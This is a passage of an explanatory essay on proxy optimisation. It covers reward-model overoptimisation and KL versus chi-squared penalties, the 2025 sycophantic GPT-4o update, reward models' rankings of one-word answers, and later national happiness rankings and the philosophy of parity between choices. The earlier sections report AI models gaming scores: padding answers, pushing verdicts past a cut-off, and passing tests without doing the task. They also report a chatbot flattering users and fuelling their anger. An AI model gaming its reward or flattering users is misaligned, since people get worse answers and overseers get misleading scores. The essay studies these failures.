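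Suppose the chance that a score exceeds *t* is 1/*t*² under the original chatbot. A trained chatbot could give answers that score above *t* a fraction 10/*t* of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would then be at least about 10 points higher, whatever the value of *t*. But the KL divergence, and with it the penalty, would shrink towards zero as *t* grows. The divergence would be 0.08 for *t* = 1,000 and 0.00015 for *t* = 1 million. If the high scores come from scoring errors, true quality barely changes, because the chatbot almost always answers as it did before. If scores instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, raising the average by 10 points requires a divergence of at least 50.

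The theorem shows that such chatbots exist but doesn't show that training will produce them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso think they are more likely to appear when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold it at a target, as some do. Once the score is already very high, making the rare absurd answers more extreme can raise the score more than keeping the ordinary ones good. A reward model with bounded or light-tailed scores would prevent this particular failure.

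The researchers also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 answers written by a chatbot. The scores were roughly bell-shaped for the chatbot's answers and for the random strings under the smaller model, but the result for the random strings under the larger model was ambiguous. The researchers also used an algorithm to search for strings that the larger model scored highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would produce a divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

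This is fairly good evidence that heavy tails were not a practical problem for these two models, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty is safe. The reassuring theorem for light-tailed errors also assumes that the errors are independent of true quality. If both conditions had held in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score would have kept rising. It fell, so if their reward models also had light-tailed errors, those errors must have depended on the quality of the answers.

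### A penalty that rises faster

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward over the behaviour of some original system. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the original did. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and the proxy is average speed. Among ordinary drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter journey times. The optimised cars blocked a motorway slip road, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but prevented the cars behind them from joining it.

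The researchers propose replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of *P*(*x*)²/*Q*(*x*) over all answers, minus 1. With both gains in standard deviations of the original system's rewards, they prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²)) / *r*.

The reason is that part of the proxy score is unrelated to the true reward, and the chi-squared divergence *χ*² limits how much a system can raise that part. With *r* = 0.7, a proxy gain of 3 and a divergence of 9, the true gain is at least 1.2. If the divergence is 18, the formula does not guarantee any true gain.

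Chi-squared divergence penalises answers the original chatbot hardly ever gave much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a chatbot always gives what used to be a one-in-a-million answer, its KL divergence is three times that of a chatbot that always gives what used to be a one-in-100 answer, while its chi-squared divergence is about 10,000 times as large. Chi-squared divergence also penalises the trick with rare absurd scores. In the example above, it stays at about 100 as *t* grows, while the KL divergence approaches zero.

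In practice the chi-squared penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty for chatbots. The original chatbot scored 16.37 from a large reward model used as the judge, and training without a penalty cut this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised the original score to 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. This difference is smaller than the variation between the five KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent. The researchers also chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer cannot do. They did not train a chatbot directly on the judge's score because they found that it could also be hacked under enough optimisation pressure.

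For systems that act over many steps, what the penalty compared mattered more than its formula. A simulated insulin pump that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the original pump's choices, but the small differences add up and push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual blood sugar levels worked much better than penalising unusual doses. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ in long conversations or when it uses tools.

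### Scores without a reward model

Developers sometimes write the scoring rule by hand. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. The score rose throughout training, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50 per cent, no better than chance, to 7 per cent. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent this.

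After training, the model gave a usable yes or no only 11 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent before. The rule kept rewarding length beyond the point where the software cut replies off, and the verdict was supposed to come last. When the model did give a verdict, it was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent before training. The later figure covers only about 35 answers, so it is unclear whether training had taught the model to avoid committing itself or had just pushed the verdict past the cut-off. Checking that every reply contained a verdict would probably have exposed the problem early.

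Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, face a similar problem when developers score them by automated tests. A program can run and pass every test without doing the task the user set, because the tests may not check everything the task requires. The score then does not reflect the failure. Sahoo and Shenk contrast legal writing with code, where a program that does not run is obviously wrong, but this does not help to identify programs that run and do the wrong thing.

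### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within about a week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

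A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at the time, but not whether the answer was true or whether acting on it turned out well. Among ordinary answers, people probably tend to like the better ones, because mistakes they notice annoy them. They are less likely to notice flattery, or to object to it. The main training signal apparently gave some weight to what these ratings leave out, and adding the ratings reduced that weight.

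OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. The results were good, as one would expect if training had raised what the test measured. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some expert testers had found the model slightly "off", but that the company went ahead because the user data were favourable. Nobody had told the testers to look for sycophancy, and the automated evaluations did not catch it.

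This is a plausible case of overoptimisation, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each of the changes may have played a part. To fix the problem, it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy but takes longer to measure.

### The greatest thing ever, in one word

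Experiments with a gold judge show that a reward model's highest scores can be misleading, but they don't show which answers score highest. With one-word answers, every candidate can be checked. Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public test, and gave each the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then had each model score every item in that model's vocabulary as an answer. These vocabularies have about 128,000 or 256,000 items, including word fragments, emoji and bits of program code.

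Some form of "love" came first in eight of the ten models, and "LIFE" and "freedom" came first in the other two. These answers are sensible, but some just below them were odd. In one model, the marker that ends a text came second and a fragment of code came sixth. Another model ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, above "hope" and "joy".

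In a search over strings of a few items, a model scored the word "LOVE" at about 4.6, but at 9.0 with asterisks around it, the usual code for bold type. Bold type does not make the answer nearly twice as good. Longer answers leave more room for such oddities, and when the search covered longer strings, the top results were often ungrammatical.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. They asked each model to score about 7,500 of these things as candidates for the greatest thing ever. On average, two models put a pair of items in the same order about 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for a model and the human ranking. "Unconditional love" came first in five models. The top items in other models included "Compassion", "Imagination", "Sports bra" and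 the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

The website's visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. The models ranked "Black people" 6,591st on average, far below the visitors' ranking of about 203rd. The researchers suspect that training against harmful text caused the low ranking, because names of minority groups appear so often in the answers that workers reject. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

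Agreement between the models and people was weaker among the visitors' 100 favourite items than across the whole list. The narrower range lowers the correlation here, as it did among NBA players, so the weaker agreement alone does not show that the models fail at the top.

Reward models disagree partly because developers build them on different language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models based on Google's Gemma with others based on Meta's Llama. The Gemma group gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", and the Llama group to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The underlying language models already differed in this way before anyone trained them on human preferences. The difference was surprisingly durable when the researchers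 trained new reward models from both families on identical comparisons.

Errors of this kind do not average out like random noise, so a developer who combines several reward models built on the same language model will keep whatever bias they share. It is harder to say which family of models is wrong. Bold type clearly does not make an answer better, and people who disagree about a legal question can look up the law. But people who agree about which of two ordinary answers is more helpful may still disagree about whether love is greater than freedom. More comparisons would show how many people take each side, but not which side is right.

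## Ranking countries by happiness

In 2026 Finland came first in the World Happiness Report for the ninth year running. Paraguay and Panama share first place in a ranking by how often people laugh, rest well and enjoy themselves. Indonesia leads a third ranking, which compares how well people's lives are going more broadly in 22 countries. These surveys measure different things that people call happiness. Better methods could reduce the errors in all of them, but would not show which of these things happiness really is.

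### What the surveys ask

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by life evaluation. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll ask people to imagine a ladder on which step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 the worst, and to say which step they are on now. The latest ranking, in *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), uses the average answer over three years, with around 1,000 people surveyed a year in most countries.

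Gallup uses the same poll to calculate a Positive Experience Index. The poll asks people whether, on the previous day, they felt well rested, were treated with respect all day, smiled or laughed a lot, felt enjoyment, and learned or did something interesting. A country's score is the percentage of "yes" answers, according to Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing* (2026).

The Global Flourishing Study asks 12 questions, each on a scale from 0 to 10, with two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. One asks how far people agree with the statement "I understand my purpose in life". VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, report the average both with and without the two financial questions.

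The main source on meaning alone is Oishi and Diener (2014), *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*. They used a yes-or-no question from the 2007 Gallup poll, which ScienceBlog quotes as "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?"

| Measure | Sample | Leading countries |
|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | 147 countries, 2023–25 | Finland, Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica, Sweden, Norway, Netherlands, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland |
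| Positive emotion | Nearly 146,000 people, 142 countries, 2023 | Paraguay, Panama, Guatemala, Mexico, Indonesia, El Salvador, Costa Rica, Philippines |
| Flourishing, without finances | 202,898 people, 22 countries, mostly 2023 | Indonesia, Mexico, Philippines, Israel, Nigeria, Argentina, Kenya, Poland, Brazil, Egypt |
| Meaning | Over 140,000 people, 132 countries, 2007 | Sierra Leone, Togo, Laos, Senegal |

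The positive-emotion scores range from 86 for Paraguay and Panama to 82 for the Philippines, according to Gallup's *Latin American Countries Continue to Lead the World in Positive Emotions* (2024) and The Philippine Star's *Pinoys among those with highest ‘positive experiences’* (2024). The last row lists the countries that The Dish's *Rich In Meaning* (2014) mentions as near the top.

Costa Rica is the only country in both of the first two rows. Helliwell and colleagues also rank countries by an average of fewer measures (laughter, enjoyment and interest). The top ten in that ranking has six Latin American countries, two from Southeast Asia, one from sub-Saharan Africa and one from Western Europe, so it can share at most two countries with their top ten for life evaluation. The meaning list includes Togo, which came last for life evaluation in the World Happiness Report of 2013, and Sierra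 Leone, which had the smallest share of people reporting enjoyment in 2024, at 32 per cent, according to Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* (2025).

The third row overlaps little with the first partly because the Global Flourishing Study covers only two of the ten countries that rank highest for life evaluation, Israel and Sweden. Israel ranked fourth for flourishing and Sweden 18th.

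### Asking the same people three questions

The rankings also change when the same people answer several questions, so different samples and years cannot explain all of the variation. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions from the Global Flourishing Study. These were the ladder, "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" and "In general, how happy or unhappy do you usually feel?" The table shows how some of the 22 countries ranked.

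| Country | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Usual happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Sweden | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Mexico | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Philippines | 14 | 5 | 7 |
| Kenya | 19 | 20 | 8 |
| Egypt | 21 | 3 | 21 |

The 22 countries make 231 pairs. The ladder and the happiness question put 172 of them, or 74 per cent, in the same order, which is about what we'd expect from two normally distributed measures with a correlation of 0.7. All three questions give the same order for 143 pairs, or 62 per cent.

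Some of the disagreement is surely ordinary error. Egypt's third place for life satisfaction looks odd beside its other two results and could come from a quirk of translation. VanderWeele and colleagues warn that people in different cultures may interpret questions and scales differently, and they decline to call their ordered averages "rankings". The picture of a ladder does not explain the disagreement, because interviewers reminded people of the ladder before the other questions too (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026, *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*).

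A person's country is also a poor guide to how happy they are. In this study, differences between national averages account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in answers to each of the three questions.

### Finland and Costa Rica

In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) used an earlier version of these rankings to argue that happiness has no single best measure. He noted that Scandinavia leads on life evaluation, Latin America on positive emotion and Africa on meaning, while Australia has relatively low rates of depression. He contrasted a Finn with high subjective well-being but little positive emotion with a Costa Rican who has the reverse.

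The regional pattern has largely lasted. According to the World Economic Forum's *These are the world’s most positive countries* (2019), nine of the top ten countries for positive emotion in the 2018 data were in Latin America, and the other was Indonesia. By 2023 Latin America had six of the top ten. Africa leads on meaning, though Laos was also near the top.

Costa Rica is no longer a good example, because it rose from 23rd for life evaluation in 2023 to fourth in 2026, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). Finland is still clearly first, with an average of 7.764, but less than one point separates the whole top twenty. Costa Rica's score of 83 for positive emotion in 2023 put it among the leading countries, which did not include Finland. Each country therefore still does better than the other on the measure Alexander assigned to it, but the typical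 Costa Rican no longer has "little subjective well-being".

People's emotions in Costa Rica and Finland are also less simple than the contrast suggests. In 2023, 45 per cent of Costa Ricans reported a lot of stress on the previous day, compared with 37 per cent of people worldwide. In 2024, Finland ranked third in the world for people learning or doing something interesting. Paraguay would now make a better contrast with Finland, because it shares first place for positive emotion but is outside the top twenty for life evaluation. Costa Rica and Mexico are the only Latin American countries in that top twenty.

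### Learning a word from clear cases

Alexander illustrates his general argument by comparing happiness with strength. People with a strong grip usually have strong arms too, so the word "strong" is useful, and everyone agrees that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than an 80-year-old woman. It is less clear who is stronger when one very strong person has a stronger grip and another has stronger arms.

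He imagines a child learning the word "happy". Her father tells her that a millionaire with a loving family, who spends his days hiking and surfing, must be very happy. Her mother tells her that a prisoner in chronic pain must be very sad. After enough cases like these, the child can use the word. But the millionaire has satisfaction, pleasure and meaning all at once, and the prisoner probably has little of any of them, so she can't tell from these cases how much each contributes to happiness. A second child could learn a different concept from the same lessons without either of them making a mistake.

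To illustrate this, Alexander draws a graph with positive emotion on one axis and subjective well-being on the other. Two lines through the points represent two people's concepts of happiness. The first person scores Finland at 5 and Costa Rica at 4, while the second scores Finland at 4.5 and Costa Rica at 5. Invented figures can reproduce these scores if, for example, the first person gives life evaluation three-quarters of the weight and positive emotion one-quarter, and the second does the opposite.

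| Country | Life evaluation | Positive emotion | First person | Second person | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5.25 | 4.25 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| Costa Rica | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| North Korea | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both people rank North Korea last, and it would be last under any other weights. Finland ranks above Costa Rica if life evaluation gets more than about 42 per cent of the weight. Equal weights would therefore put Finland ahead, but Alexander thinks there is no special reason to use them, because nobody knows how to put the two properties on a common scale or has shown that they matter equally.

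He suggests that two such people might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never notice the difference. That figure is too high for comparisons between cases picked at random. If the two properties follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.7, the people in the example would agree on about 87 per cent of pairs. Even if one weighted the properties 55 to 45 and the other 45 to 55, they would agree on only 97 per cent. But people mostly use the word for cases as clear as the millionaire and the prisoner, and they could easily agree on those for years.

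These disagreements also occur outside the tails. Kenya is in the lower half of the ladder ranking but eighth for usual happiness. The top is special because a winner has to beat all its closest rivals. With a hundred countries, the two people in the example would agree on most pairs but name the same happiest country only about half the time.

### Does meaning work against happiness?

Alexey Guzey's *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes Alexander's assumption that the ingredients of happiness tend to go together. Guzey first argues that the most meaningful lives consist of constant struggle towards an important goal, so each gain in meaning brings an equal loss of positive emotion. His examples are the head of a start-up, who describes almost unbearable stress but also great energy from creating something, and a veteran who admits to having both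 hated and loved war. If Guzey is right, meaning and positive emotion conflict in ordinary lives as well as extreme ones, so the divergence is not a tail effect.

Guzey then undermines this argument himself by adding a few examples of people whose lives are both meaningful and enjoyable, which makes the negative correlation disappear. He concludes that nobody can survey every way of living and that people pick the examples that suit their story. In his view, this makes Alexander's argument empty, because the opposite argument is just as plausible.

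Large surveys give better evidence than either set of examples. In the Global Flourishing Study, Padgett and colleagues found that people's life satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.71 with their usual happiness and 0.52 with their answers about meaning. For the ladder, the figures were 0.59 and 0.41. Two quantities that both correlate this strongly with a third cannot be perfect opposites. If *a* and *b* are their correlations with the third quantity, their correlation with each other must be at least

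*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

With 0.71 and 0.52, the minimum is about −0.23, so a perfect trade-off between happiness and meaning is impossible.

The true figure is very probably positive. VanderWeele and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent people's answers are across a set of questions. For the ten questions that don't concern money, it implies an average correlation between questions that ranges from roughly 0.24 in Egypt to 0.7 in Hong Kong. This evidence is about how people usually feel, which is not quite the emotion Guzey had in mind. It also doesn't show whether the few people with exceptionally meaningful lives enjoy life less as a result.

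For countries, however, Guzey is partly right. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a research synthesis, reports a correlation of −0.33 between a country's average sense of meaning and its average life satisfaction. If both measures followed bell curves, they would rank only about 39 per cent of pairs of countries in the same order, fewer than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Across countries the two measures tend to move in opposite directions, so Africa's lead on meaning is not a case of two closely related measures diverging at the top.

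The two findings are compatible, because people who find their lives meaningful can be more satisfied than their neighbours even if meaning is most common in countries where other things make life hard. Oishi and Diener found that religion explains part of the pattern, since people in poor countries are more religious. This held after they controlled for education, fertility and individualism. The synthesis adds that religion may help people cope with misery without making their lives satisfying.

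Life evaluation and positive emotion fit Alexander's account better. Helliwell and colleagues found that, among countries with similar incomes, health and social conditions, average life evaluation was about 0.2 points higher where the share of people reporting positive emotions was ten percentage points higher. Income and healthy life expectancy predict a country's average life evaluation but not its positive emotions, which helps to explain why rich Nordic countries do so much better on life evaluation than on positive emotion.

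### What a weighted index can settle

Combining all the measures into one score requires choosing how much weight to give each. In a weighted average of the ladder and life satisfaction scores from the Global Flourishing Study, Indonesia comes first if the ladder's weight is below about 52 per cent, Mexico if it is between 52 and 62 per cent, and Israel if it is higher. The survey data provide no basis for choosing one of these ranges over another.

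The choice of questions also matters. Including the two financial questions in the flourishing index moves Brazil from ninth place to 15th and Sweden from 18th to 13th. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* uses a different index, based on Gallup data from 2009 to 2019 on 1.2 million people in 162 countries. Australia is in its top three, with New Zealand and Ireland, and Finland is 22nd. In the Global Flourishing Study, Australia comes 19th out of 22 without the financial questions and 16th with them. The two datasets cover different years, but Australian life is unlikely to have changed enough to explain the difference.

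On its website, the World Happiness Report says one reason to avoid indices is that their weights reflect the interests of the people who build them. The ladder instead lets each person decide what counts as a good life. This is an advantage, but choosing the ladder is also a judgement about what to measure. Padgett and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people answering the ladder question think mainly about money and status, and less about things like relationships. Helliwell and colleagues also defend the ladder by arguing that its scores are more stable than reports of emotion and that national circumstances explain them better. Those are good qualities in a statistic, but they don't show that a country whose people rate their lives highly is happier than one whose people report more positive emotions.

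Padgett and colleagues would replace the ladder with the life satisfaction question. In all 22 countries, life satisfaction had a higher average correlation with the other 11 questions in the flourishing index than the ladder did. They expect this replacement to change the World Happiness Report's ranking considerably and shift attention from Scandinavia to countries such as Indonesia. But their test assumes that those 11 questions cover the right things in the right proportions, and somebody who cared only about enjoyment would want a different test.

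Readers of Alexander's post on Slate Star Codex discussed a more technical solution, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measures that captures as much of their variation as possible. One reader replied that finding the combination that varies most doesn't settle which ingredient matters most. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure counts, would still put all the weight on positive emotion. The method would help if happiness were a single quantity that every question measured with some error. Averaging would then help too, because some of the errors would cancel. According to Lomas and colleagues, Helliwell and others had earlier averaged the ladder and life satisfaction for this reason.

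Some conclusions hold whatever weights are chosen. Indonesia scored higher than Turkey on all three of the questions that Lomas and colleagues compared, so any weighted average of them puts Indonesia ahead. Only Indonesia, Mexico and Israel can come first on such an average. All three questions give the same order for 143 pairs of countries. These pairs form a partial ordering, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Here 88 pairs are unranked, including Israel and Indonesia.

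### Why more measurement does not decide it

A coach can find out whether the tallest candidate is the best player by watching the candidates play. Better translations or bigger samples would similarly reduce some of the errors in happiness surveys. But even if we knew exactly how satisfied every Finn and every Paraguayan was, how often they laughed and how meaningful they found their lives, we would still have to decide how much each of these counts before we could say which country was happier. There may be no further fact about happiness on which to base that decision.

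A hedonist would reject this. If happiness is just pleasure, the ladder is a faulty proxy for it, as height is for ability, and the right ranking depends only on facts about pleasure. Survey data cannot settle whether happiness is pleasure or satisfaction with one's life, because people on either side can accept every figure in the surveys.

Helliwell and colleagues say that "happiness" has two ordinary uses, one for an emotion and one for a judgement about one's life, and that people answering surveys seem to know which is meant. Specifying which use is meant removes part of the difficulty. But the ladder and the life satisfaction question both measure a judgement about life as a whole, and different countries still rank first on each. The top country also varies between measures of emotion. In Gallup's figures for 2024, Denmark came first for enjoyment, Indonesia for smiling and laughing,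 Vietnam for feeling well rested and Senegal for learning or doing something interesting.

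## Choosing the best possible meal

Someone choosing dinner may not have a settled idea of what they want, whereas two people who disagree about which country is happiest may each have a settled idea of happiness. In *Impossible moral problems and moral authority*, Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems could learn human values, imagines asking some friends to plan the best possible meal, judged purely as a meal. One proposes a 30-course modernist tasting menu, with each course a new adventure. Another proposes a big bowl of beef stew with fresh bread and vegetables. Either would clearly be better than cold pizza.

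The chooser worries that one of the two meals may be much better than the other, so the wrong pick would waste a lot of enjoyment. But they can't tell which they prefer, and their answer changes with their mood and the wording of the question. They can justify either meal, which Steiner thinks is remarkably like being unable to justify either. So they ring their mother, who thinks about it and suggests the tasting menu, and the friends go and have a wonderful time.

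### A ranking with gaps

Steiner's explanation is that the chooser's "better" may be only a partial ordering, like the one formed by the pairs of countries that all three happiness questions rank the same way. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, but unlike in a total ordering, some pairs may be neither ranked nor tied. In a family, for example, a woman descends from her grandmother, but she and her cousin do not descend from each other, and this does not make them tied.

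Judging meals by several standards has the same result. Suppose cold pizza scores 2 for novelty and 3 for comfort, the tasting menu 9 and 5, and the stew 4 and 9. The menu and the stew both beat the pizza however we weight novelty and comfort, but which of the two ranks higher depends on the weights, as it did for Finland and Costa Rica.

If the ordering has this gap, the mother did not discover which meal was better. Steiner says that ringing her afterwards to ask how she worked out what the chooser really wanted would be a misunderstanding. She used what she knew about her child and then made "an ordinary, contingent choice". Finding two excellent meals took knowledge and skill, but more of the same skill would not have made the choice between them more correct.

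One reader replied that nobody needs an authority to choose between two meals that are both plausibly the best. If more research won't separate them, the reader argued, the right thing is to pick one and enjoy it, and a mother's advice only makes that psychologically easier. Steiner agreed about dinner, but was thinking of an AI system choosing among possible futures too complicated for people to check. People would have to trust it to make decent decisions, without believing that its pick was the only right one. Much of that trust seems to concern whether the system can find good options, since being bad at that does far more damage than picking arbitrarily between two excellent ones.

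### Could a taste test settle it?

Another reader thought there was a fact about which meal was better, because if two copies of the chooser each ate one of the meals, one copy would probably end up happier. The same reader noted that regret complicates the comparison. A cake in the exact likeness of Justin Bieber might be less fun than it sounds, but someone who had a burrito instead might always regret missing it.

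A third reader answered that the comparison brings back the original problem. One copy might be happier while the other is more satisfied, or one might get more work done that evening while the other has eaten a better mix of nutrients. The meal that is better to eat may be worse to remember, later that night or a year afterwards. Without a way to weight all of these, there is no fact about which copy did better.

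Both readers have a point. If one copy did better on every measure, the experiment would settle the question for most purposes. With three measures that each follow a bell curve and a correlation of 0.7 between each pair, one copy would lead on all three about 62 per cent of the time. In the other 38 per cent, the answer would depend on how the measures were weighted.

A fourth reader suggested that the chooser doesn't understand their own values well enough. Steiner replied that this treats indecision as a lack of facts, which is the view the parable was meant to undermine. Steiner's essay series *Reducing Goodhart* offers a way to tell whether someone has a preference they haven't recognised or no firm preference at all. A preference is "competent" to the extent that attributing it to someone helps predict what they do in a wide range of situations. Most people competently prefer two bananas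 to one. If someone's answer depends on the order in which they heard the arguments, and attributing the preference to them explains nothing else they do, there is little reason to think they have a firm preference. By this test, the chooser may well have no hidden preference between the stew and the menu, though their choices over a few more dinners would give better evidence than a single evening.

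### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have a more formal argument that two options can be neither better, worse nor equally good. Applied to the two meals, it runs as follows:

1. The stew is not better than the tasting menu, and the menu is not better than the stew.
2. Fresher bread would make the stew slightly better than it was.
3. The stew with fresher bread is still not better than the menu.
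4. If the original stew and the menu were equally good, anything better than the stew would also be better than the menu.
5. So they are not equally good.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. If two bowls of stew were identical, serving one with fresher bread would make it the better meal. But the chooser is still undecided after the improvement, so the indecision can't be indifference between two equal meals.

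The simplest reply is that one meal is better or the two are exactly equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. Someone who is very unsure how two meals compare will still be unsure after a small improvement to one. Suppose their uncertainty about the difference in value follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation ten times the value of fresher bread. Serving the stew with fresher bread then raises the chance that it is the better meal from 50 to only 54 per cent.

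But a person who chose by expected value would then choose the stew, because they had been exactly balanced between the meals and any improvement should tip them. Somebody who remains undecided isn't weighing precise probabilities. A defender of the ignorance view can plausibly reply that the chooser's probabilities are too rough for such a small change to make a difference, but then the gap in the ranking comes from the chooser's beliefs rather than from the meals.

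Ignorance is also harder to believe in when the comparison is a matter of taste. *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) uses the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. A person who has just drunk both is in an excellent position to say which tastes better to them. If they judge that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either, it is odd to insist that one of them tastes better to that person without their knowing it.

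### Parity or vagueness?

If no standard relation holds, we could call the meals incomparable, as the philosopher Joseph Raz did with such cases. Chang argues that items can also be compared by a fourth relation, "on a par". Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, divides the case for this relation into three claims: the standard relations fail, the items are still comparable, and vagueness does not explain the failure.

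The second part depends on Chang's Chaining Argument. It starts with a stew so badly burnt that the tasting menu is plainly better, so the two are comparable. A series of tiny improvements then turns this stew into the one the friend proposed. Chang holds that no such tiny improvement can make a comparable pair incomparable. The friend's stew and the menu are therefore comparable too, and since neither is better and they are not equal, they must be on a par.

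The Chaining Argument looks a lot like the ancient paradox of the heap: if removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that both commit the same fallacy, with "is comparable with" as the vague term in Chang's argument. Chang had denied that this term is vague. But if it has an exact boundary, one of the tiny steps could cross it, and the argument needs a further reason to rule that out. This argument seems to be the weakest part of the case for parity.

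John Broome holds that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. On his view, some stews are definitely worse than the menu and others are definitely better, but for those in between it is indeterminate which is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from incomparability, because the chooser would respond to fresher bread in the same way in either case.

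Broome also argues that vagueness is incompatible with a band of stews for which it is definitely false that either meal is better than the other. The upper edge of such a band would presumably be fuzzy. For stews just above the band, it would be false that the menu was better than the stew, but indeterminate whether the stew was better than the menu. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", A is better than B if it is false that B is better than A and not false that A is better than B. These borderline stews would therefore definitely be better than the menu, so the edge would be exact. Since exact edges are hard to believe in, Broome concludes that there is no such band.

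The principle looks doubtful in other comparisons. Suppose two menus are identical except that one ends with a mint, and it is unclear whether a mint counts as a course. The menu without the mint certainly doesn't have more courses, and it isn't false that the menu with the mint does. The principle would then imply that the menu with the mint definitely has more courses, and so that a mint is a course, even though this was supposed to be unclear.

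Chang replies to the vagueness view that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, with no further question to answer. But someone who settled a hard choice between two careers that way would feel they had ignored a real question. This argument is persuasive for careers but less so for choosing dinner.

Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* proves that parity is incompatible with a model that gives each option a range of values instead of a single number, and calls one option better only if its whole range lies above the other's. A case with two improvements shows one difficulty. Suppose fresher bread improves the stew and better wine improves the menu, but neither improved meal beats the other meal in its plain form. Suppose also that the plain stew's range has a lower top than the plain menu's; the same argument works with the meals swapped. The improved menu's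 range lies wholly above the plain menu's, so it also lies wholly above the plain stew's. The improved menu therefore beats the plain stew, which contradicts the assumption. Scoring meals on the two standards of novelty and comfort avoids this problem, because the bread and the wine can each add a little without changing which meal leads on either standard.

### What the chooser should do

These views have different implications for someone who wants to maximise. If the chooser is merely ignorant, picking the wrong meal is a real loss, and further investigation is worthwhile as long as the expected gain exceeds the trouble. On the other three views, further investigation is pointless once the facts about the meals are known. If the meals are incomparable, comparing them gives no reason to choose either. Chang thinks parity leaves more room for reasoned choice than incomparability does, and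 distinguishes three senses in which choosing between such options can be rationally permissible. On the vagueness view, each acceptable way of making "better" precise yields its own best meal (or a tie), and the chooser should avoid only what is definitely worse.

Freedom to pick either meal is risky when choices come one after another. Somebody who has booked the tasting menu with better wine may swap it for the stew, since neither is better, and then swap the stew for the tasting menu with ordinary wine for the same reason. Each swap is permissible, but they end up with a meal definitely worse than the one they booked. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing anything worse than it. An ignorant chooser with fixed numerical estimates never has this problem, because the estimates rank all three meals consistently.

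### The best option and an option nothing beats

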